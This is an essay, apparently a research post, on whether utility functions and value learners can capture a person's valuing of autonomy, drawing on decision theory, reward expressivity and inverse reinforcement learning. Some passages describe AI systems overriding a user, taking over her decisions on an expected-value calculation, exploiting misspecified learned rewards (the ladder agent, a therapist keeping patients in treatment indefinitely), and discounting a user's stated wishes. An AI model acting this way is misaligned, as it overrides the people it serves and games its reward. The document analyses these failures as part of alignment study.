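Foster weakened the axioms to find out which was responsible. If adding a second option only has to leave freedom no lower than before, the ranking must either count options or treat all sets as equal. If the third axiom is also limited to adding options and allows a strict difference to become a tie, the ranking can instead have a ceiling, where more options mean more freedom up to some number, such as five, and make no difference after that. All of these rankings ignore what the options are. Foster blames the first axiom, under which a set containing only a wonderful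 job offers as much freedom as a set containing only a terrible one.

Counting is therefore a poor measure of autonomy. By that measure, Raz's man in the pit would have more autonomy with twenty places to scratch than Ann has with ten careers. The count also depends on how finely someone describes the options. If teaching in Room 1 and teaching in Room 2 are separate options, a school could double a teacher's measured freedom by offering her both rooms instead of one. A count also leaves out who chose and whether anybody manipulated the chooser. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called the counting principle naive. Foster partly defends it, arguing that it may be the best one can do when one knows only how many options there are.

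Valuing a set by its best option instead makes {A, B} equal to {A} for Ann, which leaves out the value of having a choice. Foster also discusses rankings that combine quality with quantity. One compares the best options and counts options only to break ties. It would rank {A, B} above {A}, but under it Ann would never accept a slightly worse job in return for a wider choice. Another averages a score for the best option with the number of options. This allows such trades but still gives every additional option the same weight, however bad or similar to the others it is.

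An ambitious value learner does not need to choose any of these measures, because it is trying to find Ann's own ranking. She may value a second job offer highly, a third less and a hundredth not at all. But a simple measure would make learning much easier. With ten jobs, each job can be chosen from 512 option sets, depending on which of the other nine are open, so there are 5,120 pairs of job and option set to score. A learner that assumed counting would need only ten numbers for the jobs and one for each extra option.

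### When every choice fits some function

The function can represent Ann's wish because nothing limits how much detail its objects may contain. They can include the option set, who chooses, where her wishes came from, and eventually her whole history. This makes it hard to find anything a utility function could not represent.

Including the option set in what a utility function ranks is enough by itself to cause the problem. Suppose Ben picks job A when A and B are open, but picks B when A, B and C are open. A function that ranks only jobs cannot fit both choices unless it ranks A and B equally. A function that ranks pairs, each made up of a job and the set of jobs open to him, can fit both. In the first choice, he ranks (A, {A, B}) above (B, {A, B}). In the second, he ranks (B, {A, B, C}) above (A, {A, B, C}). No pair appears in both comparisons, so they cannot conflict.

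Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, gave the argument its most general form. Let an agent's policy be a rule that specifies what it does after every possible history. Then define:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The agent gets 1 at every step for doing what it does anyway and would get less for doing anything else, so it maximises this function whatever its policy is. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, which argues against Shah's conclusion, illustrates the construction with a creature that just twitches.

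Shah used the construction to show that consistency alone does not make an AI pursue goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that the argument is technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between consistency and pursuing goals. Shah explained why the construction does not contradict the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Most of the theorem's conditions concern gambles. In a world without chance, the conditions only require a consistent ranking of outcomes, and an observer who sees an agent choose one history can always rank that history first. Shah's earlier answer to critics who deny that humans have a true utility function relied on the same freedom to fit a ranking to observed behavior.

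This makes the 2019 critic's first premise easy to satisfy but almost uninformative about people. If utility functions rank whole histories, some utility function fits Ann whether she loves choosing, hates it or tosses a coin.

The function that Shah's construction guarantees assigns no value to having a choice. If Ann takes job A, she scores 1 at each step for doing what she would do in that situation, whether she picked A over job B or A was the only job open. An AI maximising this function would therefore have no reason to keep B open. A function can fit Ann's behaviour without capturing what she values about having a choice.

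Moral philosophers have had a similar debate about consequentialism, the view that people should bring about the best outcome. A rule that forbids lying, even to stop someone else from lying, seems to conflict with it. In 1993 James Dreier argued that one could restate such a rule as an instruction to bring about the highest-ranked outcome, as long as each person had her own ranking. Ann's ranking would put a world in which she lies below one in which Ben lies, and Ben's would do the reverse. If every moral theory can be rewritten in this way, we learn nothing about what a theory requires from the fact that it is consequentialist.

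Campbell Brown replied in *Consequentialize This* (2011) that not every moral theory can be rewritten as a consequentialist one. He held that a consequentialist theory must use the same ranking for everybody, always leave people something permissible to do, and be consistent across choices. The rule against lying then cannot be rewritten this way, because no shared ranking can put Ann's lie below Ben's and also Ben's below Ann's. Someone could reject Brown's definition, but his reply shows how calling a theory consequentialist can be informative if the rankings it may use are limited.

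### Limiting the objects

Behaviour can also fail to fit a utility function if we limit what the function ranks. *A simple toy coherence theorem* considers an agent whose actions have known results and who values only the state of the world at a final time. If the agent can reach either of two final states and heads for one on Monday and the other on Tuesday, no function that ranks one above the other explains both choices. According to the essay, one must also exclude the case where all final states are equally good, because every policy is then optimal.

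Final states are too narrow for Ann, who ends up in job A either way, while whole histories are too broad. What she needs is a limited list of features. Her objects should record:

- the result, including her job and pay;
- the option set;
- who made the choice;
- whether anyone manipulated her into wanting the result.

Any two histories that match on all of these features must get the same utility. Suppose that on Monday Ann gives up 2 units of pay to pick A from {A, B} herself instead of letting an agency pick it for her, and on Tuesday she gives up 2 units to have the agency pick it. If she always prefers more pay, no function of these features fits both choices, so either her values have changed or she has made a mistake. A function of whole histories could fit both by treating Monday and Tuesday differently.

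The list does not yet deal with Ben, whose two choices never involve the same pair. One solution is to split the function into a value for the job and a value for the option set:

u(x, M) = v(x) + w(M)

Here v(x) is the value of job x and w(M) is the value of having option set M. Ann's numbers fit if v(A) = 8, w({A}) = 0 and w({A, B}) = 2. Within any one set, w(M) is the same for every job, so anyone with this kind of utility function should take the job with the highest v(x). Ben's switch from A to B violates this rule unless he values the two jobs equally. The split also cannot represent the polite dinner guest, who takes an apple only if another remains, unless taking the last apple is treated as a different result from taking one of two.

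Someone must therefore decide which differences count. The philosopher John Broome proposed treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Whether Ann chose her own job plausibly passes this test, while the day of the week normally does not. But applying the test requires judging what it is rational to care about. If Sen is right that consistency depends on something outside choice, a learner cannot get that judgment from behaviour alone. If its designers don't count who made the choice as a relevant difference, Ann's willingness to accept less pay will look like a mistake, however much data the learner has.

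The ranking must also cover comparisons that Ann can never face as choices. She cannot choose between picking A from two jobs and having A as her only option, because if she could choose the first, B would be open to her and A would not be her only option. Similarly, if she asks the agency to choose for her, she still has the final say in Feinberg's sense. She might therefore pay much less to avoid using an agency than to avoid one that chose for her uninvited. She can still rank these cases, as people can rank childhoods they might have had.

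Even Ann's option set depends partly on what could have happened, because it is {A, B} only if she could have had job B, which she never took.

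## Autonomy as a fact about what would have happened

Suppose an AI system handles Ann's job applications. She picks job A, and the system sends her acceptance. A lenient system would have accepted job B if she had picked it, while a strict system would have ignored her choice and accepted A. Because she picks A, both systems send the same message and she starts the same job, but only the lenient system leaves the decision to her.

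Ann's option set is {A, B} under the lenient system but really only {A} under the strict one, because there she would have got A whatever she picked. A function that scores jobs together with option sets can still give these cases 10 and 8, but nothing that happens to Ann shows which option set she had. To find out, an AI has to work out what the system would have done if she had picked B.

The strict system's memory contains an instruction to override Ann, so one could object that the histories differ. A complete physical description would include that instruction. But the instruction matters to Ann only because of what it would make the system do, so anyone scoring the description would still have to work out what the system would do.

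### The price of standing ready

Say there is a 0.01 probability that Ann picks B, and an override would cost her 10. A utility function that scores only what happens gives the strict system an expected cost of

0.01 × 10 = 0.1

Ann might mind much more than that. If she would give up 2 units of pay to have the lenient system instead, the function understates her objection by a factor of 20. Raising the cost of an override to 200 would produce the right total, but it would also imply that she would give up 200 units of pay to avoid one certain override, when she would give up only 10. The cost would also have to change with the probability that she picks B. It would have to be 2,000 if that probability were only 0.001, and no cost would be large enough if she were certain never to pick B.

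Someone who agrees with Pettit that being in another's power is itself a loss of freedom could have preferences like these. She might also object to the lenient system if it could override her but wouldn't, and be satisfied only with a system that couldn't override her. Ann may therefore care about what a system would do or what it could do, and a utility function needs different information to represent each concern.

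### Tasks that no reward can express

Reinforcement learning researchers have formalized versions of this problem. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked whether a designer can always find a reward that expresses the task she has in mind. They considered Markov rewards, which can depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on anything earlier. The designer could define her task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of histories. They proved that each of these three kinds of task includes some that no Markov reward can express.

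Some of these failures occur because the reward for each action doesn't depend on earlier actions. In one of their examples, an agent passes through two states and must take each of two actions exactly once. Similarly, an assistant might meet Ann twice and have to present job A at one meeting and job B at the other, in either order. Its total reward is the sum of its rewards at the two meetings. If A-then-B and B-then-A both earn the highest possible total, M, then together they earn 2M. A-then-A and B-then-B are made up of the same four rewards, so together they also earn 2M. Neither can earn more than M, so each earns exactly M, and the assistant has no reason to avoid presenting the same job twice.

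A reward that depended on the first meeting would solve this. So would using two rewards, one for presenting A and one for presenting B, and requiring at least one unit of each. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows when several rewards together can pick out a set of acceptable policies.

Another example from Abel and colleagues is closer to Ann's case. An agent starts in one state and never reaches a second, but the designer wants a policy that would take a particular action in that second state. Two policies that differ only in that state always earn the same reward. Memory doesn't help, because there is nothing to remember. Additional rewards don't help either, because both policies would earn the same amount of each.

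Abel and colleagues found the example about memory more interesting, and noted that an earlier set of axioms for rewards explicitly excludes preferences about states an agent never reaches. This exclusion is reasonable for a designer who only wants a task done, since what a machine would do in a state it never reaches doesn't affect the task. But if Ann is certain to pick A, her only complaint about the strict system is what it would do if she picked B.

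### What a system could do

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied what they call modal tasks, which concern what is possible as well as what happens. Their example is the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting state. The agent never has to go back, but it must not enter a state from which it can't return.

They defined a modal reward as a function of the state, the action and the environment's transition function. The transition function gives the probability of each next state after each action, so it determines which states an agent could still reach. A modal reward might give an agent 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering any state from which it cannot get back to the start.

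Skalse and Abate proved that in any single environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies exactly as the modal reward does. A designer who knows the environment can list the states that can't be undone and penalise each one. But no single ordinary reward matches the modal reward's ranking in every environment, unless the modal reward's dependence on the environment makes no real difference. Skalse and Abate consider such lists a poor solution because they take a lot of work to make and because the point of reinforcement learning is to specify tasks for environments that nobody fully understands.

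A modal reward could represent an objection to power by penalising any state in which some system has the means to override Ann, without anyone having to list the systems in advance. This penalty would have a practical use even if Ann doesn't mind the power. Skalse and Abate point out that an agent trained in an imperfect simulation may underestimate risks, so it is safer to keep it away from states where something could quickly go wrong than to keep it away only from states where something has gone wrong. Similarly, a system that nobody expects to override Ann might do so if its designers had misunderstood it.

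Modal rewards can also represent a machine's readiness to override Ann, but only if that machine is not the AI receiving the reward. If an AI is choosing between the lenient and strict systems on Ann's behalf, what each system would do is a fact about the AI's environment. If the AI is the system that handles her applications, its environment is the same whether it is lenient or strict. It has the same power over her either way, so a modal reward penalizes it equally for that power. The two cases differ only in the AI's policy, which Skalse and Abate's modal reward does not take into account.

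### From histories to policies

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of giving an agent an objective, to see which rankings of policies each can express. They include functions that score histories and average the scores, functions that score the whole probability distribution over histories, and functions that score policies directly.

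A function of the distribution can do things that averaging cannot, such as requiring that some history occur with at least a certain probability and adding no value for exceeding it. It could also subtract 2 from the strict system's score whenever the probability of an override is above zero, in addition to the expected penalty for the override itself. But if Ann never picks B, the lenient and strict systems produce the same distribution, so the deduction disappears and only a function of the policy can distinguish them. Subramani and colleagues proved that such a function can give different values to policies that differ only in states neither ever visits, which no ranking based on the distribution can do.

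The strict system's cost to Ann then depends on what the function scores:

| What the function scores | Ann picks B with probability 0.01 | Ann never picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Each history, then averages | 0.1 | 0 |
| The probability distribution over histories | 2.1 | 0 |
| The system's policy, along with the histories | 2.1 | 2 |

### Diamond's lottery

Economists and philosophers met a similar difficulty when thinking about fairness. Suppose Carla and David both need a kidney, have equally good claims to it, and only one is available. Many people would rather toss a coin than simply give the kidney to either of them. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, use a case like this to present a problem that the economist Peter Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, had raised for expected utility theory.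 If either patient's getting the kidney is worth 10, the coin toss is worth

½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10

which is no better than giving it to David outright. Other numbers would not help, because an average of two values can never be higher than both of them.

The preference for the coin seems to depend on something that never happens. If the coin lands heads and David gets the kidney, he has the same operation he would have had without a toss. But after a toss, it is also true that Carla would have got the kidney if the coin had landed tails.

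Some theorists think that what would have happened should make no difference to the value of what did. The economist Paul Samuelson argued that because a coin cannot land both heads and tails, what would happen if it landed one way should not affect how anyone evaluates what happens if it lands the other way. Broome cited this argument favourably and asked how an event that never takes place could change the value of one that does. Bradley and Stefánsson call the assumption that only the actual world matters "ethical actualism" and deny that rationality requires it.

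Their own theory extends the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey, which assigns values to propositions. A proposition's value is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Bradley and Stefánsson add propositions about what would have happened if things had been different. A utility function then scores lists of worlds:

u(w, w₁, …, wₙ)

Here w is the actual world, and w₁ is the world that would have been actual under one supposition, for example if the coin had landed tails. The other worlds are defined in the same way for the other suppositions.

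In the kidney case, the function can assign a value of 10 if the coin lands heads and David gets the kidney, but Carla would have got it on tails. It can assign 8 if the coin lands heads and David gets the kidney, and he would have got it on tails too. If the function scores outcomes in which Carla gets the kidney the same way, the coin toss is worth 10 and giving the kidney to either patient outright is worth 8.

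Ann's case works the same way. When she picks A and gets it, the outcome scores 10 if she would have got B by picking B, and 8 if she would have got A regardless. The difference of 2 does not shrink as she becomes less likely to pick B, because it applies even when she picks A.

Broome applied his rule for telling outcomes apart to Diamond's example, and counted getting a kidney fairly and getting it unfairly as different outcomes. Bradley and Stefánsson object that this doesn't explain what makes the lottery fair. In their theory, the fairness comes from a relation between what happened and what would have happened. In *Desirability of Conditionals* (2016), Stefánsson further argues that the value of a claim about what would have happened cannot be reduced to the value of claims about what did.

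An unrealised event can also matter because of what it suggests about what has happened or will happen, or because learning of it has effects. Bradley and Stefánsson imagine someone who eats at one restaurant and then hears that another with the same owner has poor hygiene, which is bad news about the meal she ate. If Ann discovers that her system would have overridden her, she may conclude that it will interfere with her next decision, or she may feel humiliated. A function of histories can represent both her fear of interference and her humiliation. We need to represent the unrealised event itself only if she would object to it even if nothing else followed from it and she never found out.

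Bradley and Stefánsson do not think that rational people must maximise expected utility. They prove that expected utility theory, as they define it, requires ethical actualism and requires what happens to be probabilistically independent of what would have happened. The second requirement is implausible, because someone who knows that a prize is in one of two boxes, and opens one and finds it empty, can be sure that she would have found the prize in the other. Their own theory still averages scores by probability, so an AI could maximise that average. The 2019 critic can therefore still claim that a utility function represents how much Ann values running her life, if its outcomes include events that never occur.

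The theory needs facts about what would have happened. In *Contra Counterfactism*, Hajek challenges the view that such facts are always available, which he attributes to Bradley and Stefánsson among others. He asks whether there is an exact number of heads that someone would have got by tossing a coin a thousand times. If software always responds to the same input in the same way, it is easier to establish what it would have done. But a system that chooses partly at random may have only some probability of overriding Ann, and that probability may depend on whether she picks B calmly or in a panic. The function could then score the probability of an override in each situation instead of a single fact about what would have happened.

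### Scoring the AI's own policy

When the AI that maximises Ann's utility function is also the system handling her applications, the function needs the AI's policy as one of its inputs. A simple version is:

U(h, π) = u(h) − c × D(π)

Here h is the history and π is the AI's policy. D(π) is 1 if the policy would override Ann after some choice she could make, and 0 otherwise. c is how much she minds being under such a policy; for Ann, c = 2. The AI now has to evaluate what it would do after each choice Ann could make, as well as the results of what it actually does.

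This is much harder than evaluating results. If Ann makes 20 decisions with two options each, there are 1,048,576 possible sequences of choices, and only one of them will happen. Training an AI on the results of that one gives little evidence of how it would behave in the others. Engineers generally can't work this out by inspecting a neural network either, so they would have to test or simulate it in many situations that may never arise. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive ways of specifying an objective, which include functions of policies, are intractable to optimise in general. It may be easier to give the AI no means of overriding Ann, since nobody then has to check how it would use them.

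The AI must also choose its policy as a whole and keep to it. Suppose that if Ann picks B, overriding her would spare her a loss of 15 but cause a loss of 10. Before she picks, being ready to override has an expected benefit of 0.01 × (15 − 10) = 0.05 and causes a loss of 2, so the lenient policy is better. But an AI that recalculates after she picks B will find that overriding her brings a net gain of 15 − 10 − 2 = 3 and will override her, which means it was a strict system all along.

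None of this is necessary if Ann minds only actual interference, because then 0.1 is the correct penalty and an ordinary function of histories is enough. Many people probably feel this way about at least some machines. A driver whose car brakes automatically before a collision may be glad that it is always ready to override her, and object only when it brakes for no reason. A penalty for the car's readiness would then misrepresent what she wants.

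The expected loss from actual interference is also not always small. If a strict system oversees 500 of Ann's decisions and each has a 0.01 chance of triggering an override, she can expect five overrides and a total loss of 50. An AI maximising an ordinary function would have a strong reason to avoid that loss, unless the overrides did her even more good. Scoring the policy matters most when overrides are rare and the person objects to the power itself, like the tenant who leaves a landlord she trusts completely. Ann could be such a person and pick job A, but she would also pick it if she minded only actual interference.

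## Whether behaviour reveals how much someone values autonomy

One choice of job cannot show how much Ann minds being in a system's power. A learner could watch her for longer and look for decisions in which she has to give something up to keep control. If she gives it up, she presumably has a reason, but it could be any of several, and an AI should treat her differently depending on which one it is.

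### Thirty rejected recommendations

Suppose an AI adviser makes Ann 100 recommendations in a year, about things like housing, training and pensions. Suppose also that the learner already knows how good the results would be for her, which makes its job easier. Leaving aside any feelings about who decides, every recommended option is worth 10 and every option she would find by herself is worth 7. She accepts 70 recommendations and rejects 30, so she gives up 30 × 3 = 90 by rejecting them.

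She may value making decisions herself. Suppose the 30 decisions concern her home and her work, where making the choice herself is worth 4 to her. Her own option is then worth 7 + 4 = 11, more than the 10 she would get from the advised option. In the other 70 decisions, making the choice herself is worth only 1, so her own option is worth 8 and she takes the advice.

Or she may distrust an honest adviser. She places no value on deciding for herself, but in 30 cases she thinks there is an even chance that a company paid for the recommendation, which would make it worthless. She therefore values the recommendation at ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 and takes her own option.

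Or she may keep control only as insurance. She trusts the adviser and finds deciding a chore, but she thinks the service has a 0.1 probability of shutting down one day. If she were out of practice by then, the shutdown would cost her 1,000. Making thirty decisions a year keeps her in practice, at a cost of 90 and with an expected benefit of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100.

These explanations predict exactly the same behaviour, but an AI that maximised Ann's utility would respond to each one differently:

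| Why Ann rejects 30 recommendations | What would serve her best | Effect of taking over the 30 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| She values deciding | Leaving the decisions to her | −30 |
| She wrongly distrusts the adviser | Showing her that it is honest | +90 |
| She wants to stay in practice | Finding her a cheaper safeguard, such as a second adviser | −10 |

If the AI considered the three explanations equally likely, it would expect a gain of (−30 + 90 − 10) / 3 ≈ 17 from taking over. It would therefore rather take over than leave things as they are, although this would make Ann worse off under two of the three explanations.

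That result also depends on how much deciding is worth to her, which her behaviour does not reveal. Her rejections show at most that it is worth more than 3 in those 30 cases, and she would have behaved the same way whether it was worth 4 or 10. If it is worth 10, her own option comes to 17, and taking over loses 7 on each decision, or 210 in all. The average effect is then about −43, so the AI should leave her alone.

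A learner could test the explanations by proving to Ann that the adviser is honest, arranging a second adviser in case the first shuts down, and seeing whether she still rejects 30 recommendations. If she does, she probably values deciding for herself. But she may also distrust the proof, or doubt that the second adviser would last. To rule these out, the learner must assume something about how Ann responds to evidence, and that assumption is itself part of a mistake model.

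### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Mindermann and Armstrong showed why a learner can't work out what Ann values by choosing the simplest explanation of her behaviour. A scientist would normally use that method to replace a theory that could be saved only by adding excuses.

They divided a person into two parts. A reward function R gives what she wants, and a planner p turns what she wants into behaviour, with all her biases and errors. Together they produce her policy π:

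p(R) = π

Mindermann and Armstrong assumed that the learner knows π perfectly. It can predict everything Ann will do, so it would learn nothing from watching her further. Its task is to infer p and R from π.

Without further assumptions, every reward function remains possible, because each one can be paired with a planner that produces π whatever the reward. Ann might love deciding, hate it or not care. An AI also can't find a cautious policy that does reasonably well whatever she wants. Mindermann and Armstrong used an earlier theorem to show that for any policy the AI follows, there is a reward function under which that policy falls short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

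The ambiguity between a person's values and their mistakes remains however many environments the learner sees, which makes it more serious than the other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. The learner cannot infer the scale of a person's rewards from behaviour, but this does no harm because doubling every reward leaves their preferences unchanged. Other ambiguities disappear if the learner can observe a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments.

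Preferring simple hypotheses usually rescues learning from results of this kind. Mindermann and Armstrong measured the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. They then found three pairs that fit any behaviour and are about as simple as any pair could be:

- Ann wants nothing, and her planner produces π regardless.
- Ann gets a reward of 1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else, and her planner always takes the highest immediate reward.
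- Ann gets a reward of −1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else, and her planner always takes the lowest immediate reward.

Any pair that fits Ann must contain enough information to generate her policy, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for that policy. Each of these pairs adds only a few instructions to that program, and none describes what Ann cares about. The second makes all her rejections correct by definition, just as Shah's function rewards an agent for whatever it does.

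Choosing the simplest explanation of behaviour also does not distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. If the sign of every reward in the true reward function is reversed, and the true planner is changed to reverse the signs again before it acts, the reversals cancel out. The behaviour is the same and the program is barely longer. If Ann really values making a decision at 4, then in an almost equally simple account she values it at −4, wants the opposite of everything else she seems to want, and always acts against her own wishes. An AI that maximised the reversed function would try to take away everything she cares about.

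The result depends on the programming language, because the length of a program does. One could invent a language in which the true account of Ann is a single character. The proofs apply to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. Mindermann and Armstrong also argued, but did not prove, that the true account is more complex than the three above, because a realistic planner has to contain a lot of numerical detail about people's biases. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

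They also argue that people disagree about what counts as a mistake, both between cultures and within them, and that the same person may change her mind. When the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about a well-known puzzle involving gambles, participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their view after hearing an argument against it. Ann might likewise call her 30 rejections foolish after one conversation and a matter of principle after another. Asking her which choices were mistakes would therefore not give the learner a fixed mistake model.

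Mindermann and Armstrong concluded that a learner needs assumptions about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that it cannot get these "normative assumptions" from observation. They did not think this made the problem hopeless, because people constantly judge each other's motives and often agree, so they must share some such assumptions, and a small number might be enough. People may share fewer assumptions about autonomy. One observer could conclude from Ann's rejections that she likes to run her own life, while another could see them as 30 errors that left her 90 worse off.

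### Adding a model of Ann's mistakes

The most common assumption is that people are noisily rational, so that they choose better options more often but not always. In the standard version, with only two options, the odds depend on the difference between their values:

P(accept) / P(reject) = exp(β × (value of accepting − value of rejecting))

The number β measures how reliably a person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and she makes fewer mistakes as β increases.

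Suppose a learner applies this to Ann and treats all 100 decisions as alike. Accepting is worth 10 and rejecting is worth 7 + d, where d is the value she places on deciding. She accepts 70 times and rejects 30 times, and the natural logarithm of 70/30 is about 0.85, so

d = 3 − 0.85 / β

If β is 1, d is about 2.15 and Ann likes deciding. If β is 0.2, d is about −1.25 and she dislikes it. The learner's view of how careful she is therefore determines whether it infers that she likes or dislikes deciding, and how strongly. Random noise is also the wrong model of Ann's mistakes if she distrusts the adviser, because she then makes the same mistake whenever she suspects the adviser is earning a commission. Mindermann and Armstrong point out that repeated errors of this kind mislead a learner that expects random ones.

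*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer from someone who is still discovering what is good for her, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. The weaker of the paper's two assumptions about her is only that her average loss from choosing badly shrinks towards zero over time. An observer can then do nearly as well as she does by copying her last choice, but no method can guarantee that its estimates of how much she values each option will become accurate. If Ann settled into rejecting every recommendation about her home, the observer would learn that rejecting was best for her, but not how much better it was than accepting.

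The stronger assumption is that the person is noisily rational and that her estimates of what is good for her become accurate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an observer can then work out how much she values the options from how often she chooses each one, as in the calculation for d. The method needs a value for β, however. An AI that has to weigh Ann's control against her income or health needs to know how much she values each, which it can infer only under the stronger assumption.

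A learner that makes a wrong assumption about how people treat risk can also misread their values. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, simulated a robot moving among pedestrians, along with users who compared its possible actions. Some users weighted outcomes by their probabilities, while others gave too much weight to rare disasters and cared more about losses than gains. When a learner assumed the first kind of user but faced the second, it kept choosing worse actions than a learner with the right model. Tung and colleagues suggest that the mistaken learner accounted for the users' attitudes to risk by distorting its estimate of their values. They call the results preliminary and have not yet run tests with people.

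Ann's rejections could mislead a learner in this way. Suppose each recommendation has a 0.01 probability of leading to a disaster worth −50. Its expected value is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 50 = 9.4, compared with 7 for her own option. With one of the settings Tung and colleagues used, their formula gives a probability of 0.01 a weight of about 0.08. If Ann gives the disaster that weight and the good result the remaining 0.92, the recommendation is worth 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 50 = 5.2 to her, and she rejects it. A learner that assumed she used the true probabilities would conclude that she valued deciding for herself at 2.4 or more.

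### Taking people at their word

A learner could avoid some of these difficulties by relying on what people say they want. In the 2018 discussion beneath Shah's essay, one participant proposed learning in two stages. The AI would first find out how people wanted their lives to go while they were still working out their values. They might want a safe and supportive place to think, talk to other people and solve philosophical problems, with some help from the AI but no strong pressure. The AI would then work out which future lives they would prefer and learn the full utility function only from those lives.

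Shah replied that this was still ambitious value learning, with a mistake model that assumed people could be wrong in anything they did, but not in what they said about how they wanted their lives to go. He thought this model was better than most and might work, but could still be wrong. His example was people who say they want autonomy but would have been better off letting an AI argue with them.

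The participant agreed, and admitted to being almost certainly mistaken about how their own life should go. They wanted autonomy and freedom from manipulation only because they knew of no safe way to get good results from letting an AI argue with them about their values. If they knew of one, they might well use it to avoid the trouble and risk of working out their values alone. Shah accepted that the proposed mistake model would then miss the true utility function, though the learner might still come close enough for people to have a great future.

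The participant valued autonomy as Ann does when she keeps control as insurance. A learner that took "I want autonomy" to express a final value would keep protecting the participant from persuasion after persuasion had become safe. This would waste effort and might leave them with worse values than they could have had. It seems more dangerous for a learner to discount the statement because it has concluded that its own arguments are safe, since the participant wanted protection because they could not check such a conclusion.

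Some people may want to work out their values themselves even if they could be persuaded safely. A learner could ask people whether they would still want this if they were certain that the AI's arguments were sound and would lead to good results. A "yes" would suggest that a person values autonomy for its own sake. But the learner would have to assume that people can predict their own reactions to a situation nobody has been in.

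### When a learner mistakes a means for an end

When a learner cannot tell whether Ann values deciding for its own sake, assuming that she does may not be safe. The assumption might seem to risk only some unnecessary decisions, since Ann would keep control over her life, but *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that the risk is so small.

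Marklund and colleagues argue that common methods of learning rewards tend to treat what people choose as a means as if it were an end. In their example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant watches. Her choice fits two explanations. If she likes the taste, the assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

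Their main example has three states. An agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. When it tries to leave, it has only a small probability ε of succeeding at each step. If it succeeds, it reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or go on to a goal with a large reward M. It returns to the common state after reaching the goal.

Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves on earns an average reward per step of

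ε × (M − 1) / (1 + 2ε) ≈ 0.97

which is the best it can do. Now suppose the learned reward function is right about everything except the intermediate state, to which it gives 5 instead of −1. By this function, always moving on earns about 1.03 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5. The agent therefore stays there and earns a true reward of −1 at every step, which is the worst possible average. The learned reward for the intermediate state is still far below the reward for the goal, but the agent can collect it constantly and can reach the goal only rarely.

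This error can arise from ordinary data about choices. When someone compares two short sequences of events, she considers where each one leaves her, but a common learning method assumes that she counts only what happens within the sequences. Marklund and colleagues proved that if each comparison covers a single step, and the comparisons connect all the states, the method gives each state a reward equal to its expected future benefits plus a constant. With longer sequences, it learns a mixture of rewards and expected future benefits, which they argue can still lead to severe failure.

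They also cite a real case from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player has to use a ladder to reach a key. An agent trained on learned rewards climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the learned reward function rewarded it for being close to success and it could collect that reward indefinitely.

Marklund and colleagues do not discuss autonomy, but control over decisions can also be a means that a learner mistakes for an end. Suppose Ann makes her own decisions only to stay in practice, and a learner concludes that making them is worth 4 to her in itself. Apart from any value of practice, a decision is worth 10 to her if the AI makes it and 7 if she does. The AI adds the 4 to the 7 and values leaving the decision to her at 11. It will therefore keep leaving such decisions to her after a second adviser has made practice pointless, and each one will make her 3 worse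 off while the AI records a gain of 1.

The result could be worse if the practice had a goal that Ann could reach. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder, who begin by resisting a compulsion for a minute and work up to longer periods. A therapist that had learned to value the short exercises might repeat them forever, because a cured patient would stop coming. If Ann made small business decisions to learn how to run a company, an AI that valued the decisions themselves would have a reason to keep her in training.

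The theorem about severe failure applies only to the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures when the best states are hard to revisit and an agent can stay in states that are unpleasant but useful. Much of what people do to remain independent, such as keeping their own accounts and reading contracts, is unpleasant but useful, and an AI could easily give them more of it to do.

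The opposite error is also harmful, so neither assumption is a safe default. If Ann values deciding for its own sake but the AI assumes she only wants insurance, it will find her a second adviser and take over. It will then lose 1 on each decision if deciding is worth 4 to her, and 7 if it is worth 10.

### Experiments on the value of control

Unlike an observer, an experimenter can control what a person expects to gain from deciding. Suppose Ann can either choose for herself, with a known chance of winning a prize, or let a stranger choose for her, with a higher known chance. The experimenter raises the stranger's chance until she is just willing to hand over the choice, then offers her the same two chances as plain lotteries, with no choice involved. If she values the lottery with the stranger's chance more highly, the difference measures what she was willing to give up to keep the choice.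 She knows the odds, so distrust of the stranger should not affect her decision, and she has no reason to choose for practice.

This method still relies on normative assumptions. Ann has to understand the odds, believe the experimenter, and treat a given chance of winning the same way in both parts. But these assumptions are modest, and are the kind of shared starting point Mindermann and Armstrong hoped for.

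Economists have studied this value in experiments for more than a decade. In 2014, Bartling, Fehr and Herz published *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, where "intrinsic" means much the same as "final". Owens, Grossman and Fackler published *The Control Premium* the same year, with a subtitle that describes the premium as "a preference for payoff autonomy".

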